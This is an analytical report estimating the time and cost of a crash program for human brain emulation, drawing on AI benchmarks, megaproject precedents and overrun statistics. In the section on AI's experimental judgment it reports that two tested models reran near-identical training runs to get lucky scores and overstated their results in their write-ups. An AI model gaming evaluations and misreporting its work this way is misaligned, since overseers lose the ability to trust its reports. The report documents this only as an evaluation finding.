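However, the formula assumes that the program runs the same experiments whatever AI it has. Better AI might choose experiments so well that fewer are needed. Take the experiments on lab-grown neurons, at about six months per round, and assume that 4.5 months of each round are physical and 1.5 months go on analysis and planning. Ten rounds take five years. The alternatives look like this (own calculations):

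- If AI does the digital part ten times as fast, ten rounds take 3.9 years.
- If AI makes half the rounds unnecessary but speeds nothing up, the remaining five take 2.5 years.
- If it does both, they take 1.9 years.

The estimate of five to ten years comes from the same reasoning. If 30% of the 20 years is digital work and AI makes that part ten times faster, the program takes 5.4 fewer years. If better choices also remove a third of the physical work, it takes 9.9 years, a saving of about ten (own calculation: 14 years × ⅔ + 0.6). Both the 30% and the one-third are guesses, and the one-third is less certain.

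### What the models of late 2026 can do

The frozen program would start with AI that is already very good at programming. Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks when given up to 12 hours to improve a working program, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). This skill should help with the software that moves, aligns and compresses images. AI has also already written some of the models that forecast zebrafish brain activity.

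AI also does a lot of the reading and planning. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did weeks or months of literature review, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation in hours. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness.

Specialized tools are useful too. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and related software can propose antibodies that should stick to a chosen protein. The crash program might need antibodies for hundreds of brain proteins, but technicians would still have to make each one and test it in expanded tissue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge using specialized tools.

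Many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists for a report that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The respondents came from online panels, which may overrepresent heavy AI users.

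### Can AI choose the right experiment?

If needing fewer experiments is worth more than analyzing them faster, the most important measurements are of AI's judgment. The best ones come from AI research, where experiments are cheap. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight research problems to 20 AI models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The models and experts only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on one GPU. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less computing time (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4).

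This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Another year at that rate would make it 16 times higher. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of speed, doubles only every 14.6 months, so another year would improve it just 1.8-fold (own calculations). Freezing AI would therefore greatly slow the program in reaching results that experts can already reach, but slow it much less in getting beyond them.

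Results in brain research are also slower and harder to judge than in these tasks, which had clear scores that usually took under ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. A bigger concern for biology is that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a result was luck, while the best experts measured the random variation first. In an animal experiment, discovering that a result was luck could take months.

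Epoch AI, a research group, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a harder test (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it hadn't seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for slower training, and Fable 5's didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical training to get lucky scores, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still couldn't match it.

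The evidence from biology is thinner and less favorable. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on real records from drug discovery and genomics labs. The agents read each record up to the point of a decision, then had to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the lab had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The test has only 20 tasks, and a lab's own decision isn't always the best one. Even so, the program can't count on its frozen models to choose experiments well, which is the skill that could cut the number of rounds.

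In two trials, AI helped novices more with biology tasks on a computer than with work in a physical lab. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with AI beat people without it on seven of eight computer-based benchmarks, and AI alone often did better still. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), access to AI didn't help more people complete the main sequence of lab tasks, although it did help them get further through the steps. Participants with and without AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

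The lab trial probably understates what AI can do now. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) reviewed the transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, while 2026 models were more accurate. Neither trial measured how much AI helps an experienced technician, which is what planners of a crash program would need to know.

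### One year after superintelligence

The case that freezing AI matters enormously comes from the 2026 LessWrong post on emulation and AI. Its author imagines that superintelligence already exists when the work starts. Tracing and proofreading become almost free, and AI designs the experiments and writes better simulations of molecules. The remaining physical steps mostly have to happen in order:

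1. Learn enough about how neurons behave to build a model worth testing.
2. Scan a mouse, emulate it and compare it with real mice.
3. Scan and emulate a human.

He puts the minimum at about six months. That assumes simulations can replace most of the slow experiments, everything works the first time, and the program spends around $10 billion on equipment. He thinks over a year is more realistic, and adds that a careful team might want to emulate monkeys before a human.

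The six months look too short even for superintelligence, because the scan would need so many microscopes. He assumes fast expansion microscopes that would need about 16,000 scope-years for a human brain, so finishing the scan in three months would take 64,000 of them (own calculation). By his figures, the world makes a few hundred research light-sheet and confocal microscopes a year. He expects manufacturing to run in parallel with the research, but someone would have to build or convert the factories first. He also doesn't expect superintelligence to find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, since any method has to extract petabytes of detail from deep inside the tissue.

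Schons argues the other side. He expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply through a long chain of steps. Many of the skills take years of hands-on training, and the combined recording and scan of a zebrafish brain took hundreds of attempts to get one good data set.

He is right about speed, as the formula shows, but gains in reliability do multiply across steps. If each step of a 30-step experiment succeeds 95% of the time, only 21% of attempts reach the end, so a team needs 4.7 attempts on average. If better troubleshooting raised each step to 99%, 74% would reach the end and the team would need 1.4 attempts (own calculation). A model that did no lab work itself could thus cut the physical work by two thirds, provided it could work out from photographs and lab notes why steps fail.

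### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two estimates conflict less than the gap between one year and two decades suggests. The post's author broadly accepts Schons's dates for a world where AI doesn't get there first, and neither writer thinks intelligence can make chemistry or cell growth much faster. Schons is forecasting a whole field, which has to raise money, make mistakes and repeat its work, while the post describes a single, nearly perfect pass through the steps.

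Schons's date for a human emulation is about 22 years away. To finish in one year, AI would have to cut 95% of that time (own calculation: 21 ÷ 22). This is impossible if most of the 22 years go to physical steps that no one can skip, but quite possible if they go mainly to repeated work and waiting for funds. The remaining disagreement is over how often even a superintelligence would have to return to the lab.

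The program would probably have to scan and emulate a mouse more than once. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an idea costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A superintelligence could draw better conclusions from an experiment than people do, but it couldn't get information the experiment didn't collect. If the first mouse emulation failed because the scan had missed an important molecule, the program would have to scan another mouse.

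Three years therefore seems a safer guess than one. If superintelligence arrived five years into the 20-year program, the program would finish in year 8 if the remaining work took three years, or in year 6 if it took one, as the post assumes. Freezing AI would then delay emulation by 12 to 14 years (own calculation). Anyone who wants a pause because superintelligence is dangerous would presumably accept that delay, since the faster route requires building superintelligence.

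### What each reading of the freeze slows down

Under the baseline reading, tracing networks keep improving, so the freeze mainly affects work that requires judgment: choosing experiments, working out why they failed, and deciding when a model is good enough. It would also slow any work that depends on smarter robots. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments labs can automate so far are mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

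People can still get more out of a frozen model. In *LabBench*, one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had knowledge they had failed to use, so experienced staff could learn to supply such hints. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, although the efficiency gain could be due to chance. A crash program can afford the extra cost, since an Opus 5.5 run in their study cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

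Under the stricter reading, the program could take far longer, because it couldn't retrain tracing networks on human tissue. If PATHFINDER cut proofreading only tenfold, 500,000 proofreaders would need 30 to 72 years, compared with 4 to 9 years if it cut proofreading the full 84-fold (own calculation). If the same rule covered the networks that predict proteins from a general stain, the program might also have to image the brain several times instead of once. A ban on improving these narrow tools could therefore delay the program more than the freeze on general models would.

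On the strictest reading, the program also couldn't use AI to write code or analyze data. If that doubled the six years of digital work in the 20-year example, the total would rise to 26 years (own calculation). The delay should be smaller than that, because a crash program can hire more programmers, and the FlyWire team did most of its tracing of a whole fly brain before such models were very useful.

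Model fitting could run into legal trouble under any of the three readings. With the moderately complex neuron model, a fitting run would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations after 29 days of simulated brain time (own calculation, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second). The treaty's exemption for safe, application-specific AI might cover a brain model, but the program would have to settle that with the inspectors long before it had a human brain to fit.

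## What do past megaprojects suggest about time and money?

Five famous megaprojects cost between roughly the planned amount and 15 times as much. Two finished on time or early, while ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, will take nearly three times as long as planned.

| Project | Planned time | Actual time | Planned cost | Actual cost | Peak share of national income | Knowledge at the start |
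|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 3 years | 3.5 years | $2.2 billion | $33 billion | 0.4% | Fission known, but no chain reaction yet |
| Apollo | Under 9 years | 8 years | $240 billion | $309 billion | 0.4% | Physics known, much of the engineering not |
| Human Genome Project | 15 years | 13 years | $7–8 billion | About $7 billion | 0.004% | A working method, but far too slow |
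| Large Hadron Collider | 11 years | 14 years | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | Under 0.01% | Smaller colliders worked |
| ITER | 10 years | 28 years or more | $10 billion | Up to $66 billion | Under 0.01% | Smaller reactors worked, but the design was immature |

Costs are in 2025 dollars (own calculations, except for Apollo's actual cost). The shares for the collider and ITER are rough estimates for all member countries combined. The collider's costs cover materials for the machine, but not staff or detectors. CERN approved the collider in the mid-1990s for 2.6 billion Swiss francs and spent about 3.8 billion.

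According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, planners originally expected the atomic bomb to cost $148 million, but it cost $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time. The bomb was less than a year late, though.

Apollo's cost in today's dollars depends on how one adjusts for inflation. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion in the money of the time and converts it to 2025 dollars with a NASA index of aerospace prices. The Congressional Research Service gives a lower total of $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $147 billion in 2025 dollars after ordinary inflation (own calculation). The planned cost in the table uses the $20 billion that James Webb, then head of NASA, quoted in 1961.

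ITER's total cost is the least certain. The European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) puts the 2001 estimate at €5.9 billion, with Europe paying about 45%. Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026) reports that auditors now expect Europe's share alone to reach €25.8 billion. If the other partners' shares grew as much, the total would be about €57 billion (own calculation), but this is probably too high because Europe's figure includes some administration and side projects. The start date has slipped from 2016 to 2034, and Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* adds that experiments with the full fuel mixture will not start until 2039.

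In this small sample, costs grew most on the projects that people knew least about how to build. This suggests that the cost of an emulation project could grow a lot, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The physicists of 1942 at least had a theory of what a bomb needed. The sample also makes megaprojects look more successful than they are, because it leaves out those that were never finished. For example, Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, in 1993. It had been due in 1999, at a projected cost of $11 billion.

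### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is the closest precedent for mapping a brain. It read the roughly 3 billion bases (chemical letters) of human DNA, using a method that already worked but was very slow. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed a 15-year project at about $200 million a year. In *The Human Genome Project* (2003), Francis Collins, Morgan and Patrinos describe how they and others ran the project. Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health's part of it, is not the Logan Collins who works on X-ray imaging.

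The work went through these stages:

1. From 1990 to 1998, researchers mapped landmarks along the chromosomes, improved the sequencing machines and practiced on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and the roundworm.
2. From April 1999 to June 2000, they produced a draft of the human genome.
3. By April 2003, they had corrected the draft and closed most of its gaps.

In February 1999, nine years into the 15-year Human Genome Project, its centers had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. At that rate the project would have finished decades late. But the automation, software and better machines were nearly ready, and by January 2000 the 20 centers were reading 1,000 bases per second. The best laboratories of the mid-1980s had managed about 1,000 per day, a rate about 86,000 times slower (own calculation). A brain program could also spend most of its years on tools and show few results until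 late, which would make it hard for outsiders to distinguish from a program whose tools don't work.

Producing the sequence was a fairly small part of the Human Genome Project's cost. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide and that correcting it cost another $150 million. Including mapping and earlier sequencing, the first genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Most of the remaining budget went to new technology, other organisms and research on ethics. A brain emulation budget that covers only scanning and tracing could similarly leave out a large part of the cost.

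After adjusting for inflation, it seems safer to say that the Human Genome Project met its $3 billion budget than that it came in under it. Accounts usually put its cost at $2.7 billion, but the yearly figures in the US Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003, before adjusting for inflation. The National Institutes of Health's part of that is $2.7 billion (own calculations), so the usual figure may leave out the Department of Energy's part. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* describes the $2.7 billion as the institutes' cost in 1991 dollars, but the yearly figures give that amount without any adjustment for inflation.

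Most of the fall in sequencing costs came after the genome project had ended. NHGRI estimates that a second genome of the same kind would have cost about $50 million in 2003. A draft cost $14 million in 2006 and less than $1,500 by late 2015, after new kinds of sequencing machine arrived. By 2022 the cost was $525, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. Costs have therefore fallen tenfold about every four years since 2003 (own calculation), compared with every 17 years for mapping a neuron. The later genomes were less polished than the first, however. A crash program for emulation would probably pay the high early prices, as the genome project did.

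Competition sped up the Human Genome Project. In May 1998, a private company, Celera Genomics, set out to sequence the genome, and the public project's scientists feared that researchers would have to pay for a subscription to use the result. In February 1999, Francis Collins proposed finishing the public draft 18 months earlier than planned. The sequencing centers would have to increase output about tenfold within months, though nearly every earlier attempt to grow by more than two- or threefold in a year had failed. The new machines also worked badly for the first few months, but the centers still finished the draft in June 2000.

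Celera deserves only part of the credit for the faster schedule, because some center directors had been asking for one since the mid-1990s. The race also encouraged a rough product. The June 2000 draft had more than 150,000 gaps, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. Maher reported in *A Flood in Genomics* that only 55% of the genome was finished nine months after the draft's publication. Rival emulation teams might likewise hurry to announce a partial map or an unconvincing emulation.

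The genome project's results were easy to check, an advantage that an emulation program won't have. Two other centers rechecked random samples of each center's work against a target of 99.99% accuracy, and they could do this without knowing what any gene did. A second team could check a connectome in much the same way, by proofreading random neurons again, but an emulation also has to behave correctly in situations that nobody has recorded. A generic emulation doesn't even have an original person to compare it with.

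The human genome sequence declared finished in 2003 covered 92% of the genome, and another group completed the rest only in 2022. About 70% of the original sequence came from one donor and the rest from 19 others. Combining donors worked because people's genomes, unlike their brains' wiring, line up almost letter for letter.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Critics of emulation often cite two European projects that tried to simulate brains in detail. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. In 2009 he said of building a human brain, "we can do it in 10 years", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*

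Blue Brain ended in 2024 without having built a model of a human brain. Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* states that the project modeled 70 million neurons, about as many as a mouse has, and 88 billion synapses, and that it employed more than 350 people over the years. But there is no complete mouse connectome, so the team used algorithms to work out a plausible one. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* states that the models capture average information and aren't exact copies of any specific brain. "Mission Accomplished" is fair if the mission was to build a reference model of a mouse brain and software for other researchers, but not if it was to do what Markram promised in 2009.

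Markram also founded the EU's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that funders promised it €1 billion and that it received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Markram said the project could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade, which many neuroscientists doubted from the start.

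In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter to the European Commission protesting the project's management and science, and hundreds eventually supported it. The project's board replaced the three-person committee with a larger one in early 2015. A group of 27 mediators recommended that the project do less and set concrete goals it could reach in time.

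The project's researchers made a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions, a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons, and personalized models that surgeons are testing in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients. The project also left behind EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and simulations. The researchers did not simulate a whole human brain at the level of cells.

*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation for the European Commission, is much more positive than many outside critics are. According to the evaluation, the project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, especially those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it. Such targets are reasonable for a shared platform, but a project could meet all of them without getting any closer to an emulation.

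The Human Brain Project's failure is weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because the project never tried to map every synapse in a human brain. It also spread its money thinly across 155 institutions, an average of €3.9 million each over ten years (own calculation). But the failure shows what can happen when a leader sets a date before anyone has a method, and when the participants don't agree on what they are building.

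It is also a reason to be suspicious of optimistic forecasts. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Nature that the project might not have gotten funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". People who want funding for emulation today have the same incentive to set overly ambitious goals, and most published estimates come from people enthusiastic about emulation.

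The US BRAIN Initiative, which also started in 2013, was more cautious and mostly paid for tools to record and map brains. In 2014, its advisers asked for $4.5 billion and called their own cost estimates "extremely optimistic" (Grens, *BRAIN Initiative Asks for $4.5B*). Lifeboat Foundation's *How the world's biggest brain maps could transform neuroscience* estimates the initiative's cost at $6.6 billion up to 2027, about nine times what the Human Brain Project received. Only about 2% of that is for BRAIN CONNECTS, the program for mapping the mouse brain (own calculation), so the total is weak evidence of what a concentrated effort to map a brain could achieve.

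### Adding the usual overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies megaprojects at Oxford, has collected data on more than 16,000 projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Average overruns differ a lot by type of project.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share at least 50% over budget | Average overrun in that group |
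|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 119% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 48% | 427% |

Delays are usually smaller than cost overruns. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014) found in *Should we build more large dams?* that, on average, dams cost 96% more and took 44% longer than planned.

Flyvbjerg recommends using such data to correct new estimates, a method called reference class forecasting. The planner finds a group of similar past projects, checks how far each exceeded its original estimate, and raises the new estimate accordingly. The increase is larger if the planner will accept less risk of a further overrun.

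Suppose managers expect a brain program to cost $100 billion and take 20 years (round numbers for illustration). The average overrun for nuclear power would raise the cost to $220 billion, and the average delay for dams would extend the schedule to 29 years (own calculations). But averages can mislead. If the program's cost overruns followed the pattern of IT projects, $150 billion would be enough 82% of the time, but the average cost in the other 18% of cases would be $547 billion. If they followed the pattern of nuclear plants, $150 billion would fall short more than half the time.

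It isn't obvious that any of these groups fits. Flyvbjerg generally measures overruns from the decision to build, when engineers have some sort of design, but nobody has a design for a human emulation. ITER had a design in 2010, but it was immature, and the European Commission partly blames the cost estimates based on it for the project's later overruns. Statistics on finished projects also can't be used to estimate the chance that a research program never finds a method.

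It would make more sense to estimate the research and the human scan separately. For the research, which would last until the program had emulated a mouse and chosen its microscopes, the number of failed attempts matters more than the average overrun on projects such as dams. The human scan would then be a large industrial job, and ordinary overrun statistics would be a decent guide. It might even do better than average because it would use thousands of identical microscopes, and Flyvbjerg finds that projects do well when they repeat the same small unit many times. Solar power, the best example, has an average overrun of only 1%.

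Adding Flyvbjerg's average overruns to Schons's upper figures would count much of the same risk twice, because those figures already allow for a human emulation costing ten times as much and taking 20 to 50 years longer than Schons expects.

### What extra money buys

Amdahl's law limits how much extra money can speed up a program, just as it limits faster AI, because money helps only with work that managers can divide. If a 20-year program had 8 years of steps that must happen in order and 12 years of divisible work, doubling the people and machines would cut the 12 years to 6, and the program would still take 14 years (own calculation from assumed numbers).

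| People and machines | Total time | Saved by the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary budget | 20 years | – |
| 2 times | 14 years | 6 years |
| 4 times | 11 years | 3 years |
| 8 times | 9.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 8.75 years | 9 months |

In practice, the later doublings help even less, because experienced staff have to take time to train new ones, and suppliers raise their prices when one customer wants everything they make. A program also can't start at 16 times its ordinary size. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over ten years, or $800 million a year. Davidad's $500 billion over 15 years would be $33 billion a year, about 42 times as much. Even if spending could triple every year, which is the upper end of what the genome centers usually managed, reaching that level would take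 more than three years (own calculation).

The Manhattan Project avoided some delays by developing two bomb fuels at once, enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington State. If one had failed, work on the other would already have been under way. A brain program could similarly develop electron microscopes, expansion microscopy and X-ray imaging side by side. If each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 64% with two methods and 78% with three (own calculation). The third method adds less than the second, but developing a method costs little compared with building the full fleet of microscopes. The extra methods wouldn't help if all three failed for the same reason, for example because none of them captured a molecule that turned out to matter.

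The Manhattan Project also built factories before their designs had been proven. It put up a huge uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, before anyone had made a satisfactory version of the filter the plant depended on. Such a gamble can be worthwhile even when it is likely to fail. Suppose a microscope factory costs $5 billion, and building it early would save two years if the design works. If each year of delay costs $10 billion in salaries and other overheads, the early factory is worth building when the design has more than a 25% chance of working (own calculation: $5 billion ÷ $20 billion).

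The same approach went wrong at ITER. Builders worked on the main buildings while the central organization kept changing the components that would go inside them, and the partners supplying the parts had to pay for the changes. In December 2015 Europe's agency for the project estimated its extra costs at over €2 billion. The partners then gave the director-general more authority over the whole project and set up a shared fund to pay for design changes, which gave the central organization a reason to make fewer of them. Assembly has since gone better, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of nine main sections almost six months ahead of schedule. A brain program that starts building its factories early would need one person with the authority to freeze a design, and money set aside to fix mistakes in it.

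The timing of the money matters too. Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, because most of the difficult work was in developing the rockets and spacecraft. The Planetary Society argues that space projects without enough early money miss their deadlines and cost more. For emulation, the equivalent would be to spend heavily on microscopes, tissue preparation and research into the rules of neuron behavior well before scanning a human brain.

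### How much money is available?

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of US national income. The same share today would be about $125 billion a year (own calculation, based on national income of $31 trillion), nearly four times the yearly cost of davidad's plan. The US could therefore afford most of the programs in the published estimates if it gave one the same priority as the bomb or the Moon landing.

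Private investors can also raise sums on this scale. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is almost three times the cost of Apollo, even at the Planetary Society's high estimate (own calculation). But the commitments aren't cash in hand, and Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in a single quarter to help pay for them. An emulation program might earn nothing for 20 years, so it would probably need funding from governments or very patient philanthropists.

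Maintaining the funding could be harder than raising it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Manhattan Project and Apollo both responded to a perceived threat and had one clear goal, and that their funding fell quickly after its peak. US government research on energy technology received $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo, but over 35 years and with several conflicting goals, and people generally consider it less successful. The genome project's budget grew every year from 1990 to 2003, but it was much smaller. None of these projects sustained spending near 0.4% of national income for 20 years.

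## What total duration and cost do the parts add up to?

Under middle assumptions, a crash program that started in January 2027 would take 28 years to produce a generic human emulation, finishing at the end of 2054, and would cost about $270 billion. If nearly everything went well, it would take 15 years and cost $46 billion. If most things went badly, it would take 70 years and cost $1.8 trillion. The table gives these totals and those for the other two products, with costs in 2026 dollars (own calculations).

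| Product | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human connectome | 10 years, $41 billion | 16 years, $190 billion | 29 years, $910 billion |
| Generic emulation | 15 years, $46 billion | 28 years, $270 billion | 70 years, $1.8 trillion |
| Personal emulation | 20 years, $88 billion | 37 years, $440 billion | 88 years, $2.9 trillion |

All three cases use the baseline reading of frozen AI, under which tracing networks can keep improving. The low and high cases are unlikely because they assume nearly all good luck and nearly all bad luck, respectively. All three also assume that the program eventually succeeds, and nobody knows how likely that is.

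### The order of the stages

The middle case allows for one failed attempt at a mouse. It runs like this (own calculations, in years from the start):

| Stage | Begins | Ends | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish emulation | 0 | 5 | Nothing |
| First mouse emulation, which fails | 3 | 10 | Rules of neuron behavior from the fly or fish |
| Second mouse emulation | 10 | 13 | An explanation of the failure |
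| Monkey emulation | 11 | 16 | A working mouse model |
| Building the imaging plant | 12 | 17 | A choice of microscope and protein labels |
| Human scan | 17 | 22 | The plant and a successful monkey emulation |
| Tracing and proofreading | 17 | 24 | Images of each block |
| Building the model | 22 | 26 | The map, at least in part |
| Testing | 26 | 28 | A complete model |

These stages would take 43 years if run one after another, so overlapping them saves 15 years. Most of the overlaps risk little. For example, the program scans its first mouse before the fly or fish emulation works, and at worst has to scan another. Ordering the plant a year before the second mouse passes its tests is riskier, because the microscopes may be the wrong kind. The experiments on lab-grown neurons run alongside the animal stages. At two rounds a year, there is time for 26 rounds before the second mouse emulation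 is finished.

The five years for the first animal come from the middle of Schons's range of three to eight. The mouse would take seven years. Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million worth of microscopes, at $250,000 each, could image its whole brain in 3.75 years, and the remaining time is for tracing, modeling and tests. Schons thinks recording every neuron in a mouse may not be possible until late this century, if ever, so the program would have to test its model against recordings of parts of the brain and against the animals' behavior.

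Failures late in the program are much more expensive than earlier ones. A failed mouse emulation adds three years and about $5.5 billion, including salaries. A failed human emulation adds 11 years and about $130 billion if the fault is in the scan, because the program has to scan, trace, model and test another brain (own calculations). If only the rules of neuron behavior are wrong, the program can keep the map and might lose just a few years.

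The other cases use the following numbers of years, counting only the time that each stage adds after overlaps (own calculations).

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Mouse | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Second attempt at a mouse | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Waiting for the plant and any monkey | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Human scan | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tracing after the last image | 1 | 2 | 4 |
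| Finishing the model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Repeating all four human stages | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 15 | 28 | 70 |

Mapping a human connectome requires a mouse map for practice, but not working animal emulations. The three cases allow 5, 7 or 12 years to develop the methods and make the mouse map, then 1, 2 or 3 years of waiting for the plant, and the same times as above for the human scan and tracing.

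The program finishes a generic emulation before attempting a personal one, because scanning destroys the brain and it can't replace the donor if it scans the wrong things. It then scans and traces the chosen person's brain, and spends 1, 2 or 4 years building and testing the model. In the middle case, the program could scan this second brain as soon as the plant is free in year 22 and finish after 31 years instead of 37, but it would destroy the brain before anyone knew whether the first scan had worked.

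### Is a monkey worth the trouble?

A monkey's brain is between a mouse's and a human's in size, which is one reason to emulate a monkey before a human. The data figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the volumes follow from those figures at two bytes per 10-nanometer voxel (own calculation).

| Brain | Data | Volume | Compared with the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 exabyte | 500 mm³ | 1 |
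| Marmoset | 11.6 exabytes | 5,800 mm³ | 12 times |
| Macaque | 208 exabytes | 104,000 mm³ | 208 times |
| Human | 2,400 exabytes | 1,200,000 mm³ | 2,400 times |

Zanichelli and colleagues report that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those of mice, so rules that work in mice might fail in primates. Mice would also count as legally blind, which makes them a bad test of a model that has to see like a person.

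The case against using monkeys is partly ethical and partly practical. *A high-throughput neurohistological pipeline for brain-wide mesoscale connectivity mapping*, a paper on marmosets, points out that methods developed for mice don't automatically carry over to primates, because researchers can use far fewer animals and the brains are larger and vary more between individuals. If a program needed ten tries to get one good data set, it probably couldn't make that many with monkeys. It can also practice slicing and scanning on donated human brains, so monkeys are mainly useful for comparing a model of a primate brain with recordings and behavior from living animals.

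The mice described in *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026), whose cortex grew from human-derived cells, may be a partial substitute. They could help show how human neurons behave in a living brain, but not whether a model of a large primate brain works.

A marmoset stage seems worth including, but a macaque stage probably isn't. At the middle case's prices, scanning and tracing would cost about $0.6 billion for a marmoset and $10 billion for a macaque (own calculation, by volume). The marmoset stage also adds no time in the middle calendar, because it ends a year before the plant is ready. If the plant were ready sooner, skipping the stage could save up to three years. Including it would then save time on average only if it lowered the chance of a failed human scan by more than 27 percentage points (own calculation: 3 ÷ 11 years). A reduction of four points would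 be enough to save money on average, given $2 billion for the stage and $3 billion for three years of salaries (own calculation: $5 billion ÷ $130 billion).

### Building the plant

Zanichelli and colleagues compare the facility for a human brain to a modern semiconductor plant, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Five years to design and build the imaging plant is in line with that but not generous, because chipmakers have built many such plants and can buy existing machines. Data centers are quicker to build. xAI installed the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus center in about four months.

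Making the microscopes will probably take longer than constructing the building. The middle case needs 19,200 of them, and companies now make only a few hundred suitable ones a year. The LessWrong post estimates that parts for 16,000 would cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion and that assembling them would take 500 to 2,000 workers, so assembly looks manageable and the bottleneck would be the supply of lenses and cameras. A smaller plant should come first, and the mouse stage would be the natural time to build it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts a prototype "brain emulation fab" in its $100 million tier.

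The wet lab is modest by comparison. The post divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of 1 mm³ and estimates that each takes four to five days to prepare, mostly waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. For a one-year scan, about 6,500 blocks would be in preparation at any time. After swelling, they would take up 25 to 30 m³ and need 10 to 20 rooms of racks.

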